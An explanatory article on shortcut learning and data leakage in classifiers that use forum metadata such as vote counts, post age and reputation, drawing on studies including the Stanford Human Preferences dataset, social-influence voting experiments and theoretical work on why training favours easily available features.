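# Shortcut learning from metadata: classifiers that rely on vote counts and post age instead of content

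## What a metadata shortcut is

A metadata shortcut is a rule a classifier uses to judge an item by recorded facts about it, such as its vote count or age, instead of by its content. The rule works on data similar to the classifier's training data, but fails on other data where judging the content would still work. Classifiers can easily learn such rules from online community data, because almost every post, answer or account has counts and dates attached, and these often correlate with what the classifier is meant to detect.

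Suppose the owners of a programming forum want software to pick out good answers. Experts read several thousand old answers and mark each one good or poor. For every answer, the software receives the text, the number of votes, the age (how long the answer has been up) and the author's reputation score. It then picks one answer in each of a few hundred threads it was not trained on, and the experts agree with the pick nine times in ten. But the software has only learned to pick the answer with the most votes, so it would do just as well without the text.

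The forum is invented, but the inputs are realistic. *An empirical assessment of best-answer prediction models in technical Q&A sites* (2019) includes an answer's upvotes minus its downvotes among the features for predicting which answer a questioner will accept, along with the time between the question and the answer. (That study uses "age" for this delay, which never changes once the answer is up. The age in the forum example keeps growing.)

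### Why a good test score can mislead

The forum's software is a classifier, a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes, here good and poor. An answer's label is the class the experts gave it, and a feature is any piece of information the classifier receives. Wording and length are content features because they come from the text. Votes, age and reputation are metadata features. The vote total is also a popularity count, a running total of other people's reactions.

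A training procedure adjusts the classifier's rule until its output matches the labels as often as possible on a set of labelled examples, the training set. The procedure does not favour the features a human expert would consult. Developers then count how many examples the classifier gets right in a held-out test set, which contains labelled examples not used in training. This catches a classifier that has merely memorised its training examples.

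Testing on held-out data doesn't catch a classifier that just picks the answer with the most votes. Developers usually split their data at random, so the training and test answers come from the same forum, years and voters. If the most-voted answer is the good one in nine out of ten training threads, it will also be the good one in about nine out of ten test threads.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularized the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which illustrates the problem with a toy example. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify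 by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). More pictures with the same layout and sizes would not distinguish these rules.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on fresh data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. Most possible rules fail even on the training data, as "call every answer good" would on the forum. Some fit only the training data, such as a list of the ID numbers of all the good answers. A smaller group, which includes the vote rule, also works on fresh data from the same source. Only a few of those still work when the data differ systematically, and the intended rule should be among them. Such a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is usually called distribution shift.

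The forum is messier than the stars and moons because votes and expert verdicts disagree in one thread out of ten. The answers on which they disagree are conflict cases, where the metadata points to one label and the true label is the other. The vote rule gets every such thread wrong, yet it scores 90%, the same as a classifier that reads the text carefully and makes random errors in one thread out of ten. A same-source test set therefore holds some evidence of the shortcut, but it shows only in which answers were wrong, not in the overall score.

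Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted a cue in their data to measure how much a model's score can hide when its test and training data come from the same source. They took short texts labelled with one of four emotions and inserted the word "honestly" into none of the neutral texts, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. After training on these texts, BERT, a language model from 2018, correctly labelled 91.4% of a test set with the same pattern but only 20.3% of one with the pattern reversed, a weakness that could not be seen from the first score. A full reversal is harsher than most changes a forum model would encounter, since moving to a new community seems more likely to weaken the link between votes and quality than to reverse it.

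### Balanced accuracy and AUC

Plain accuracy, the share of items a classifier labels correctly, is misleading when one class is rare. If 10 answers out of 100 are good, a program that labels every answer poor is 90% accurate but identifies none of the good ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. This program gets 0% on the good answers and 100% on the poor ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. A classifier that correctly labels 8 of the 10 good answers and 72 of the 90 poor ones scores 80% on both measures, which is below the first program's plain accuracy but well above its balanced accuracy.

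AUC (area under the curve) applies to classifiers that give each item a score instead of only a verdict. It is the probability that a random positive item, here a good answer, scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose the score is the raw vote count, two good answers have 40 and 12 votes, and three poor ones have 25, 6 and 3. That makes six pairs of one good and one poor answer. The good answer has more votes in every pair except 12 against 25, so vote count alone, without any of the answers' text, gives an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83.

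A model that receives both metadata and text may therefore reach an AUC of 0.83 without using the text. One way to check is to train a second model on the metadata alone, called a metadata-only baseline, and compare the two AUCs.

### Shortcuts in social data

In recent work on news and social media, such baselines have exposed flaws in some popular datasets. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a widely used collection of 21,417 real news articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Each article has a subject tag, and no tag appears on both real and fake articles. A classifier given only the tag labelled every held-out article correctly. Verma then removed the tags, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, and trained models on the remaining text. These models still scored close to perfect within the collection,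 but their AUC was only between 0.54 and 0.57 on LIAR, a separate set of fact-checked political statements. Some of that drop may come from the change of genre, since the LIAR statements average 18 words and the articles about 415, but the results give little evidence that the models can recognise falsehood.

*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu et al., 2025) applied the reversal test to misinformation detectors. In one training set, for example, false items were mostly negative in tone and true ones mostly positive, and the test set reversed the pairing. On a collection of Twitter rumours, one detector's accuracy fell from 85% with ordinary training data to 35%. Accuracy barely moved on several other datasets and rose on a few, so a cue's effect depends heavily on the dataset. The cues were properties of the text, such as tone and topic, not metadata.

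Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that writes replies from Reddit users' comments, may be the closest thing in everyday use to the forum example. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions three times each and compared the comments it used with those it didn't. A comment one standard deviation higher in its thread's score ranking had 2.88 times the odds of being selected, the largest association they found. The median selected comment appeared 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest.

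This association doesn't show that the tool uses a shortcut. Goyal and colleagues could observe only the tool's inputs and outputs, so they can't tell whether it reads scores at all. Highly voted comments may simply answer the question better. The link with visibility remained after they checked for that explanation, so relevance is less likely to account for the whole effect. Showing that the tool uses a shortcut would also require cases where votes and quality don't match and the tool follows the votes.

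### Leakage, shortcuts and legitimate cues

Not every model that leans on votes has a shortcut. It may have a different fault, leakage, or no fault at all.

Leakage means training a model on information that would not be available when it has to predict. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) describes it as information about the target "that should not be legitimately available". Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, give the example of a model that predicts high blood pressure partly from whether the patient takes drugs for it. Doctors prescribe these drugs after diagnosing high blood pressure, so the information is available only once the prediction is no longer needed.

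Forums have many values like this because their databases overwrite old numbers with new ones. An author's reputation, downloaded three years after an answer was posted, may include points from that answer. *Characterization and Prediction of Questions without Accepted Answers on Stack Overflow* (2021) leaves out reputation and all information about answers for this reason. Its model has to predict, before a question is posted, whether it will get an accepted answer, so using values recorded later would falsely improve the results.

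A shortcut feature's value is available at prediction time, but its link to the label is specific to the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, traces such links to two origins. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, and perhaps good answers attract more votes on most forums. Other links come from how the data was gathered. If the forum's owners had taken their good answers from a "top of the month" page and their poor ones from the newest threads, votes would separate the two almost perfectly, but only in that dataset.

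A legitimate cue is a feature whose link to the label holds wherever the model will be used. It needn't cause the label. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night. The phase of the moon accounts for both, so changing the tide would not brighten the sky, but the relationship is stable enough to be useful. The survey instead counts a correlation as spurious whenever the feature is not part of the intended way of solving the task, however strong the correlation is. By that standard, votes could never be a proper basis for judging correctness, even on a forum where they always tracked it. For someone deciding whether to keep a feature, whether the link will last seems the more useful question, partly because they can use data to answer it.

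Researchers sometimes use "leakage" and "shortcut" for the same case. Kapoor and Narayanan extend "leakage" to any spurious relationship that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They give pneumonia detectors that do badly on X-rays from new hospitals as an example of leakage, while Geirhos and colleagues give them as an example of a shortcut. The narrower sense of "leakage" is useful in practice because it separates two faults that need different checks. A developer can find leakage in the narrow sense by checking when each value was written to the database. Finding a shortcut usually requires conflict cases or data from another source.

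### One vote count, three verdicts

Which of the three names fits a vote count depends on the task.

Suppose the forum wants to forecast at noon which answers will be the most popular by midnight. The noon vote count is a legitimate cue, and an excellent one, since it is an early reading of the very quantity the forum wants to know. (The midnight count would be leakage. It is the label itself.)

Now suppose the task is to find correct answers, as in the original example. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of what Reddit users reward, treats a post's score as a sign of community approval, not as a guarantee of accuracy or quality. Approval and correctness may coincide on a forum where the voters are experts who test the code before they vote. If the software only judges answers on that forum, and the voters keep their habits, the vote count could pass as a legitimate cue even for correctness.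 The same rule is a shortcut once the software is used on a second forum where people vote for jokes.

On some platforms, votes carry hardly any information about content. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 97.3% of comments on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, have no upvotes. Upvotes have a correlation of 0.063 with word count and 0.018 with the presence of a link, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Length and links are crude stand-ins for quality, so a subtler connection could exist. But a classifier that had learned to pick the most-voted comment would mostly be choosing among comments with no upvotes.

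Finally, suppose the forum must rank an answer published a minute ago. The training answers had years to collect votes, but this one has had no exposure, meaning no time in front of people who could react to it. The mature vote count that the model learned from does not exist yet, so using it in training was leakage. The age feature is also unreliable here, because the training data had no answers less than several months old. This fault is easy to overlook because the database returns a vote count of zero for the new answer instead of an error, and the model ranks the answer last regardless of its text.

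## How votes and age come to predict the label

Votes and age can predict a label well for four reasons. Developers may have made the label from votes. The database may have recorded the vote count after the outcome had already changed it. The items in the two classes may come from different periods or different parts of the site. And older items have had longer to collect votes, so a count partly measures how long an item has been up. This effect of age is the hardest to avoid, because it occurs even when nobody made a mistake collecting the data.

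### Labels made from votes

Expert labels are expensive and votes are free, so developers often use votes to make the label. They might call an answer good if it scores 10 or more and poor otherwise. A classifier that also receives the score can then label every answer correctly by finding the threshold. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) classes this as feature-to-target leakage, in which one or more of the features are used to construct the target.

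This problem can arise even when the model is allowed to use the feature. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) discusses illnesses that doctors define by a set of physiological measurements. A model can properly use those measurements, since doctors also diagnose the illness from them. But the measurements are then both the model's inputs and part of the label's definition, which the paper treats as a separate fault from leakage. Similarly, anyone can look up the scores of old forum answers, but a perfect test result would show only that the classifier had recovered the threshold the developers used to define the label.

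Deleting the score column may not be enough, because other columns, such as an answer's position on the page or its author's reputation, may also depend on the votes. Guts (2018), in *Target Leakage in Machine Learning*, recommends having a data dictionary and understanding what every column means.

Developers often replace an author's name with the share of that author's answers labelled good, a technique called target encoding. If they compute the share from the whole dataset, each test answer's own label goes into its feature. For an author with two answers, that label makes up half of the average. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) measured the effect using random categories unrelated to the label, so any gain was false. The AUC of a logistic regression (a simple weighted-sum classifier) rose by 5.87 percentage points with about two items per category and by 0.61 with fifty.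 Forums tend to have many authors with only one or two answers, and the error is largest for those authors.

### Counts recorded after the outcome

Suppose the forum wants to predict which answer a questioner will accept. When the questioner decides, two answers have 4 votes each. The forum then moves the accepted answer to the top of the thread, where it collects another 30 votes while the other answer collects 6. In a dataset downloaded a year later, the accepted answer has 34 votes and the other has 10, but it leads only because acceptance brought it more votes. The counts were tied when the questioner decided, so they could not have been used to predict the choice.

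Kaufman and colleagues gave a formal account of this fault in 2011 and extended it in *Leakage in data mining*. Their central idea is legitimacy. A feature is legitimate for a target if the people using the model can observe it when they need to infer the target. If $y$ is the target and $\text{legit}\{y\}$ is the set of everything observable for that purpose, a model is free of this kind of leakage only if every feature $x$ satisfies

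$$x \in \text{legit}\{y\}.$$

Both counts would appear in a column called "votes", but only the count of 4 is in the set, not the count of 34, so checking column names isn't enough to tell which values are legitimate. Kaufman and colleagues recommend tagging values with their legitimacy as they come in, usually by time, then training the model only on values that would be legitimate for the prediction in question. They call this a learn-predict separation.

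The order of the processing steps also matters. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a paper on predicting students' outcomes from learning software logs, requires developers to discard all records after the cutoff before aggregating anything. A forum that stores the time of each vote can drop the votes cast after acceptance and count the remaining 4, but one that stores only the total of 34 can't recover that number. Ranks and averages have the same problem. If the forum computes an answer's rank within its thread from today's totals, the rank reflects later votes, even if every answer in the table was posted before the cutoff.

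Deployed systems have had similar problems. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, cites a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic that used antibiotics as a feature, which is the same fault as using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. The running list in Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* includes a 2018 review of software engineering research that found temporal leakage, where information from a later time reaches the model, in 11 of 58 papers. On the forum, this fault turned a tie into a 24-vote lead. Sharma's modest gains don't show how large its effect can be, because that benchmark leaves out measurements from after the outcome.

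### Classes collected in different ways

Suppose the forum's developers want to detect spam. Moderators delete spam, and the database keeps deleted posts for only a month, so the developers pair last month's spam with genuine posts drawn evenly from the past ten years. All the spam is less than a month old, but only about one in 120 genuine posts is. A rule that labels every post less than a month old as spam would catch all the spam and misjudge fewer than 1% of the genuine posts, for a balanced accuracy of about 99.6%. On the live site, the same rule would flag every new post, because all new posts are less than a month old.

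Votes would also separate these classes, because moderators removed most of the spam before many people saw it. The age rule, at least, is a shortcut rather than leakage, since a post's age is available at prediction time. The subject tags in Verma's news collection predicted the label for much the same reason, and collections of bot accounts can have this flaw too.

### Age, exposure and votes

The remaining route can arise without any mistake by the developers, on any site where people vote over time. An answer's vote count rises with its exposure and with its quality, meaning how likely a reader is to upvote the answer after seeing it. Older answers have had more exposure because readers have had longer to see them, so age raises the vote count without improving quality.

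Suppose answer A in a thread has been up for 10 hours and earns 2 votes an hour, so it has 20 votes. Answer B in the same thread has been up for 4 hours and earns 3 votes an hour, so it has 12. Readers upvote B 50% more often per hour, so ranking the two answers by score gets readers' preference backwards.

The inference also depends on when the developers download the data. If both rates hold, the answers will be tied at 36 votes each eight hours later, and B will lead after that. If people stop voting on the thread before then, A stays ahead. In general, the older answer has more votes whenever its extra time outweighs its slower rate of earning votes. Here A has been up 2.5 times as long as B, and B earns votes only 1.5 times as fast.

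How age helps a classifier depends on where the label comes from. If the label is "got more votes", age predicts it directly, and the older answer is probably the one with more votes. If experts set the label, age alone may predict nothing, but it becomes useful when combined with the vote count. For example, two answers may have 20 votes each, but one took 10 hours to collect them and the other took 4. A model with both features could compute something like votes per hour, which is a better measure of appeal than the total.

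Dividing votes by hours corrects only roughly for age, because a post gets more views in an hour near the top of a busy page than in an hour at the bottom of a quiet one. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) gives the formulas that Reddit and the technology news site Hacker News used at the time to rank posts. Both raised a post for its votes and lowered it for its age. On Reddit, a post needed ten times the score to make up for being 12.5 hours older. An old post has therefore had more total exposure than a new one, but most of it probably came early. Within a thread, early comments have the advantage. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018), a survey of Reddit research, describes a study of three Reddit communities in which high-scoring comments tended to come earlier in the discussion than low-scoring ones.

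### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

This problem arose in the widely available Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), and its creators documented it. SHP contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, and the label marks the one that readers preferred. Developers use such pairs to train reward models, which score a language model's replies during its training.

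Kawin Ethayarajh, one of the dataset's creators, described the work in reply to a user in an online thread titled *Any Discussion in the original paper*. The team started with the obvious rule that readers prefer the comment with the higher score. They then measured how much V-usable information the text of the comments contained about these labels.

V-usable information is the amount by which an input helps a given family of models, V, to predict a label. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta used it to compare the difficulty of datasets in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2022). To estimate it, a developer trains one model from the family on the real inputs and another on blanks. Each model gives the correct label some probability $p$ and pays a cost of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. The measure is the difference between the two average costs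 on held-out data:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest average log loss that models in the family can reach without the input, and $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest they can reach with it. If two labels are equally common, a model that sees no text can do no better than give each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. If the best model that reads the text always gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, its loss is 0.32 bits, so the text holds 0.68 bits of usable information. A value of zero means that the text doesn't help models in that family, though a stronger family might still be able to use it.

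The same subtraction for a single example gives its pointwise V-information, or PVI. A pair whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 has a PVI of 0.85 bits. If the correct label gets 0.2, the PVI is −1.32 bits, which means the text lowered the probability the model gave to the correct label.

Ethayarajh reports that the raw Reddit pairs contained zero usable information for two language models, Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-3 Curie. The team then looked at the pairs that were easiest to learn, those with a high PVI, and found that the higher-scoring comment was always the later one. They concluded that earlier comments had had more time to collect votes, and kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had the higher score and was posted later. For T5-xl, a larger version of T5, the filtered data contained about as much usable information as Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons.

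A head start could remove nearly all the information that a comment's quality gives about the label. In 50 of 100 made-up pairs, the earlier comment is better and always gets the higher score. In the other 50, the later comment is better but overtakes the earlier one only 10 times. The score therefore picks the better comment in 60 pairs. Even a model that could judge quality perfectly from the text would get only about 0.03 bits of information about each label, which a real experiment might easily measure as zero. Only 10 pairs remain after the filter, but the label is right in all of them.

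This example doesn't explain why the later comment won in all the easy pairs, since the better comment also wins in the 50 pairs where it came first. One possible reason is that a late comment has to be much better to overtake an early one, so the difference is easier to see in the text.

T5 and GPT-3 Curie could not use this shortcut because they received only the text. Age had corrupted their training labels, and their input contained nothing that identified the unreliable ones. A model that also received the timestamps could have done well on the same data. In the made-up example, choosing the earlier comment matches the label 90 times out of 100, while a perfect judge of quality matches it only 60 times, so training would reward the model for ignoring the text.

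After filtering, a model that sees timestamps can still predict the label from age, but the rule is reversed and has no exceptions, because the preferred comment is always the later one. The published files include both comments' timestamps and scores, so if a developer used every column as a feature, the model could predict the label perfectly from either the timestamps or the scores.

The documentation contradicts itself on the direction of the filter. One selection rule in Stanford's dataset card is that the preferred comment A "was written no later than B", the opposite of Ethayarajh's account. But in the card's introduction, the preferred comment comes after the other, because a higher score for an earlier comment could simply reflect more visibility. The card also defines a field for the number of seconds by which the preferred comment came after the other, and specifies that it is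 never negative. The team must have kept pairs in which the later comment scored higher, and the selection rule looks like a mistake. Following it literally would keep the pairs in which exposure could explain the result and discard the informative ones.

The time filter's share of the improvement is less certain, because Ethayarajh gives no figures apart from the zero and the team also applied other filters. According to Stanford's card, for example, the post had to score at least 10 and each comment at least 2. The resulting labels are clearly learnable, since a T5 model fine-tuned on them picked the preferred comment in 72.8% of test pairs.

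The filter also discards some useful comparisons. It would drop answers A and B from the earlier calculation because the older one has the higher score. The dataset would then miss B's greater appeal, which is the kind of preference its makers wanted to capture.

### How early votes bring later votes

Vote counts depend on time, and they also may not reflect independent judgements, because people on most sites see the current score before they vote and it may influence them. Ordinary data can't show how much, because a high score may result from high quality, earlier votes or both. To measure this influence, researchers have to change some scores at random.

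In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. Raising a comment's rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and increased its final rating by 25% on average. Lowering a rating had no matching effect, because other users corrected it. The site did not move highly rated comments up the page, so the 25% increase came from people seeing the rating. On a site that sorts by score, an early upvote would also bring a comment more readers.

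Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran an experiment on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, their program found the newest post and randomly chose whether to upvote it, downvote it or leave it alone, sometimes waiting up to an hour before voting. They recorded the final scores four days later. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that a single vote had a large effect among the 93,019 posts.

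In MusicLab, an older experiment, participants could listen to unknown songs and download them. Matthew Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of nine separate "worlds". In eight, the site ranked songs by downloads within that world and displayed the counts. In the ninth, it shuffled the songs and hid the counts. As Stoddard recounts, the best songs were more popular on average, but a song could top one world and go almost unheard in another. A later analysis of the same data found that the counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Popularity in that experiment therefore seems to have worked mainly by giving songs more exposure. The ratings experiment points to a second effect, on the votes themselves.

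Position may matter more than a visible score. Stoddard compared articles that entered Hacker News's main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes and within half an hour of submission. Whether an article started on the first page or a later one depended largely on what else was in the ranking at that moment. The median final score was 35 for articles that started on the first page and 5 for those that started on the second. This sevenfold difference compares with the 25% from manipulated ratings, although the two figures come from different sites and measure different things.

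The SHP filter can't remove any of these effects. A later comment may have overtaken an earlier one because it was better, or because a couple of early upvotes attracted more. Stanford acknowledges the problem in the dataset card and warns that models trained on the data may not work where people vote without seeing the score.

### How far popularity tracks quality

Evidence from Reddit and Hacker News suggests that vote counts are some guide to content, even though much else affects them. Stoddard defined an article's quality as the score it would have received if the site had shown every article to the same number of people and hidden the votes. To estimate it, he recorded votes and positions every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. His model treats the number of votes in each interval as the product of factors for the article's position, age and current score, and a constant for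 the article itself, which is the estimate of quality. If articles in position 12 usually get 4 votes in ten minutes and one gets 8, the model attributes the excess to that article.

Stoddard could check the method on MusicLab, where the shuffled world provided a direct measure. Estimates from the eight worlds with visible rankings predicted downloads in the shuffled world well, apart from a constant factor.

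On the real sites, the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 for Hacker News (1 would mean identical orderings). For five Reddit communities, it ranged from 0.54 for world news to 0.75 for "today I learned", a community for surprising facts. Articles of similar quality often ended with very different scores, but few mediocre ones reached the top. These correlations may be somewhat too high, since the same votes went into both the quality estimates and the scores. Quality here also means appeal to voters, not accuracy, and Stanford's card for SHP includes a similar warning about the preferred comments.

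These figures leave out articles that almost nobody saw. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 reached the main ranking, so Stoddard had too few observations to estimate the quality of the rest. Research on reposts suggests that some of the missing articles were good. Medvedev and colleagues cite a finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Stoddard found that, among videos with more than a million YouTube views that eventually did well on Reddit, only 59% succeeded on the first submission. A high vote count on these sites is therefore fair evidence that readers liked an item, but a low count may only mean that few people saw it.

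## Why training favours a single count over the text

A classifier given both the full text of every answer and its vote count can still rely mostly on the votes, even if the text alone would be enough to label every answer correctly. Two properties of a feature help explain this. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily the model can extract it from the input. A vote count is more available because it is a single number that the model can use directly, whereas judging correctness from the text requires combining many words.

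### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial datasets in which they could vary how predictive a feature was separately from how available it was. Each example had a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, the core feature and the potential shortcut. The core feature's sign matched the label 90% of the time, and the potential shortcut's sign matched it between 50% and 90% of the time. The team multiplied each number by an amplification factor, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input, and added the two together. Amplification makes a feature more available but no more predictive, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

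Some use of the less predictive feature is reasonable, since two imperfect clues can be better than one. The team therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. For both, they measured how much more closely decisions followed the shortcut than the core feature, and they called the difference between the two results the shortcut bias. A bias of zero means the network relies on the shortcut as much as the best possible classifier does.

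When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied too heavily on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could favour the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, networks were biased towards the shortcut when it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, even though the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

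Linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, showed little bias towards available features over more predictive ones. Adding one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, was enough to produce this bias.

Hermann and colleagues also derived the direction of the bias for a very wide two-layer ReLU network. If feature $i$ has amplification $a_i$ and its average value in the positive class is $\mu_i$, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. Suppose one feature is right 90% of the time and a second has three times its amplification. Taken literally, the result means that the network is more sensitive to the second feature if that feature is right more than about 67% of the time. The derivation assumes very little variation within each class and approximates the ReLU network, so it predicts the direction of the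 bias more reliably than its size.

Amplification is only one way to make a feature more available. In another experiment, the team passed the core feature through extra random network layers, which the model had to undo before it could use the feature. This also made the model rely more on the shortcut. It may be the closer analogy to votes and text, because a developer can easily rescale a vote count, but the model has to infer correctness from the text. The team found similar biases in image classifiers, including one that relied too much on the larger of two shapes. They didn't test votes or other social metadata, so applying their results to a forum is an inference.

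### A linear example

A count can dominate even in a linear model, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the content feature is +1 for a good answer and −1 for a poor one, the count feature is $+B$ or $-B$, and both agree with the label on every training answer. The model labels an answer good if the weighted sum of the two features is positive.

The margin is the score multiplied by the label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Many pairs of weights give every training answer a margin of at least 1. The model could use only the content, only the count, or a mixture. The pair with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights, is

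$$(w_{\text{content}}, w_{\text{count}}) = \frac{(1, B)}{1 + B^2}.$$

With $B = 3$, the weight is 0.1 on content and 0.3 on the count. A good answer with a high count gets 0.1 from its content and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 from its count, so the count supplies 90% of the score. If a good answer has a low count, its score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and the model labels it poor, even though the content feature matched the correct label for every training answer.

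Training favours the count because gradient descent, the usual procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature. If the count's values are three times as large as the content's and both weights start at zero, every step adds three times as much to the count's weight. The count then contributes nine times as much to the score, because both its weight and its value are three times as large.

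Conflict cases would change this. Suppose the training set also contains a good answer with content +1 and count −3. The weights now have to satisfy two conditions:

$$w_{\text{content}} + 3w_{\text{count}} \ge 1, \qquad w_{\text{content}} - 3w_{\text{count}} \ge 1.$$

Adding them shows that the content weight must be at least 1, and the smallest-norm solution is (1, 0). A single conflict case is enough to remove the count from the model, at least if training continues long enough to reach that solution.

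### How a model can memorise the exceptions

This result may not protect the forum in the first section, even though one in ten of its threads was a conflict case. Real models have more than two features, and they can use the extra ones to memorise the exceptions.

Suppose the conflicting answer includes a long error message with 36 strings that appear in no other training answer. Each string has its own column, which is 1 for this answer and 0 for the rest. The smallest-norm solution now has a content weight of 2/11, a count weight of 3/11 and a weight of 1/22 on each string. An ordinary good answer scores 2/11 + 9/11 = 1, as before. The conflicting answer gets 2/11 from its content, −9/11 from its count and 18/11 from its strings, for a total of 1. A new conflicting answer without those strings scores −7/11, so the model gets it wrong.

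The sum of squared weights is 0.18, compared with 1 for the model that uses content alone. Five unique strings would be enough for the count to outweigh the content. But memorising takes more unique strings per case as exceptions accumulate. With ten conflict cases, each would need more than 45 of its own.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied data with one feature that always matched the label, a shortcut with larger values that matched it 90% of the time, and many columns of random noise. When the training data can be separated perfectly, gradient descent with the standard logistic loss approaches the max-margin solution, which is the smallest-norm solution in the example above. They proved that this solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the exceptions are few enough,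 the shortcut's scale is large enough and there are enough noise columns.

In one experiment, a linear model trained on 1,000 examples labelled all of them correctly. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, and still hadn't risen above chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

This sort of memorising can occur even when a model has fewer adjustable weights than training examples. Puli and colleagues observed it with 300 weights and 1,000 examples. Having more weights than examples, called overparameterisation, does make memorising easier, and researchers often blame it. Puli and colleagues also point out that an earlier proof, in which the model learned only the perfect feature, assumed there was no noise. The two-feature example above makes the same assumption, which explains why one conflict case was enough there.

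To counter the shortcut, the team penalised very large margins. A model that uses only content has the same margin on every training answer, whereas one that relies on votes has larger margins on ordinary answers than on conflict cases. They tested several such penalties on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, where mentions of groups such as Muslims or women can act as a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and group mentioned, rose from 60.1% with ordinary training to between 67.8% and 69.9%. The shortcut in this test was in the text, so the results don't show how well the penalties would work on vote counts.

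### Why the two linear results differ

The forum example and the proof by Puli and colleagues do not contradict the finding that linear networks have little shortcut bias, because that finding rests on different assumptions about the data.

In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, both features were sometimes wrong, often on different examples. They trained the networks to minimise squared error, which gives a linear model one best way to combine the two features. Tripling the values in a column cuts its best weight to a third and leaves the predictions unchanged. On the forum, content and count agree on every training answer, so many combinations fit equally well, and the scale of the columns determines which one training reaches. Similarly, a model can fit every example in the proof either with the perfect feature or with the shortcut and noise.

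Their theorem for linear networks doesn't rule out a dominant count either. In the forum example, its formula gives the content and count weights in the ratio 1 to 3, as above. This network is unbiased by the theorem's definition because bias there means that a particular kind of rescaling changes the pattern of the outputs. In a linear network, that rescaling changes only their overall size.

### Which feature the network learns first

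Availability also affects the order in which a network learns features. One way to analyse this is with the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Mathematicians can break the kernel down into eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output across the data. In a very wide network trained with squared error, each pattern's error shrinks independently, at a rate set by a number called its eigenvalue $\lambda$:

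$$\text{error remaining after time } t = e^{-\eta \lambda t},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the content and count features from the example were uncorrelated, their eigenvalues in a linear network would be 1 and 9. By the time the content error had halved, the count error would have halved nine times, to about 0.2% of its starting value.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied data in which most examples share a shortcut and a few don't. They proved that, in linear networks, the patterns tied to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. These patterns can also keep more influence after training. Suppose one cluster holds 90% of the examples and another holds 10%, and their means are at right angles, each at a distance of 1 from the origin. With a variance of 0.5 within each cluster, their formula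 gives the larger cluster's pattern a weight of 0.64 and the smaller cluster's pattern a weight of 0.17. With no variance, both weights are 1, which is another reason to be careful with theorems that assume very little variation within each class.

Lim and colleagues also proved that, as the penalty on large margins grows, a linear model approaches the one that squared error would produce, which can still rely on the shortcut. The preference for large margins is therefore not the only cause of the problem. The team's experiments with larger networks used images of birds, faces and digits.

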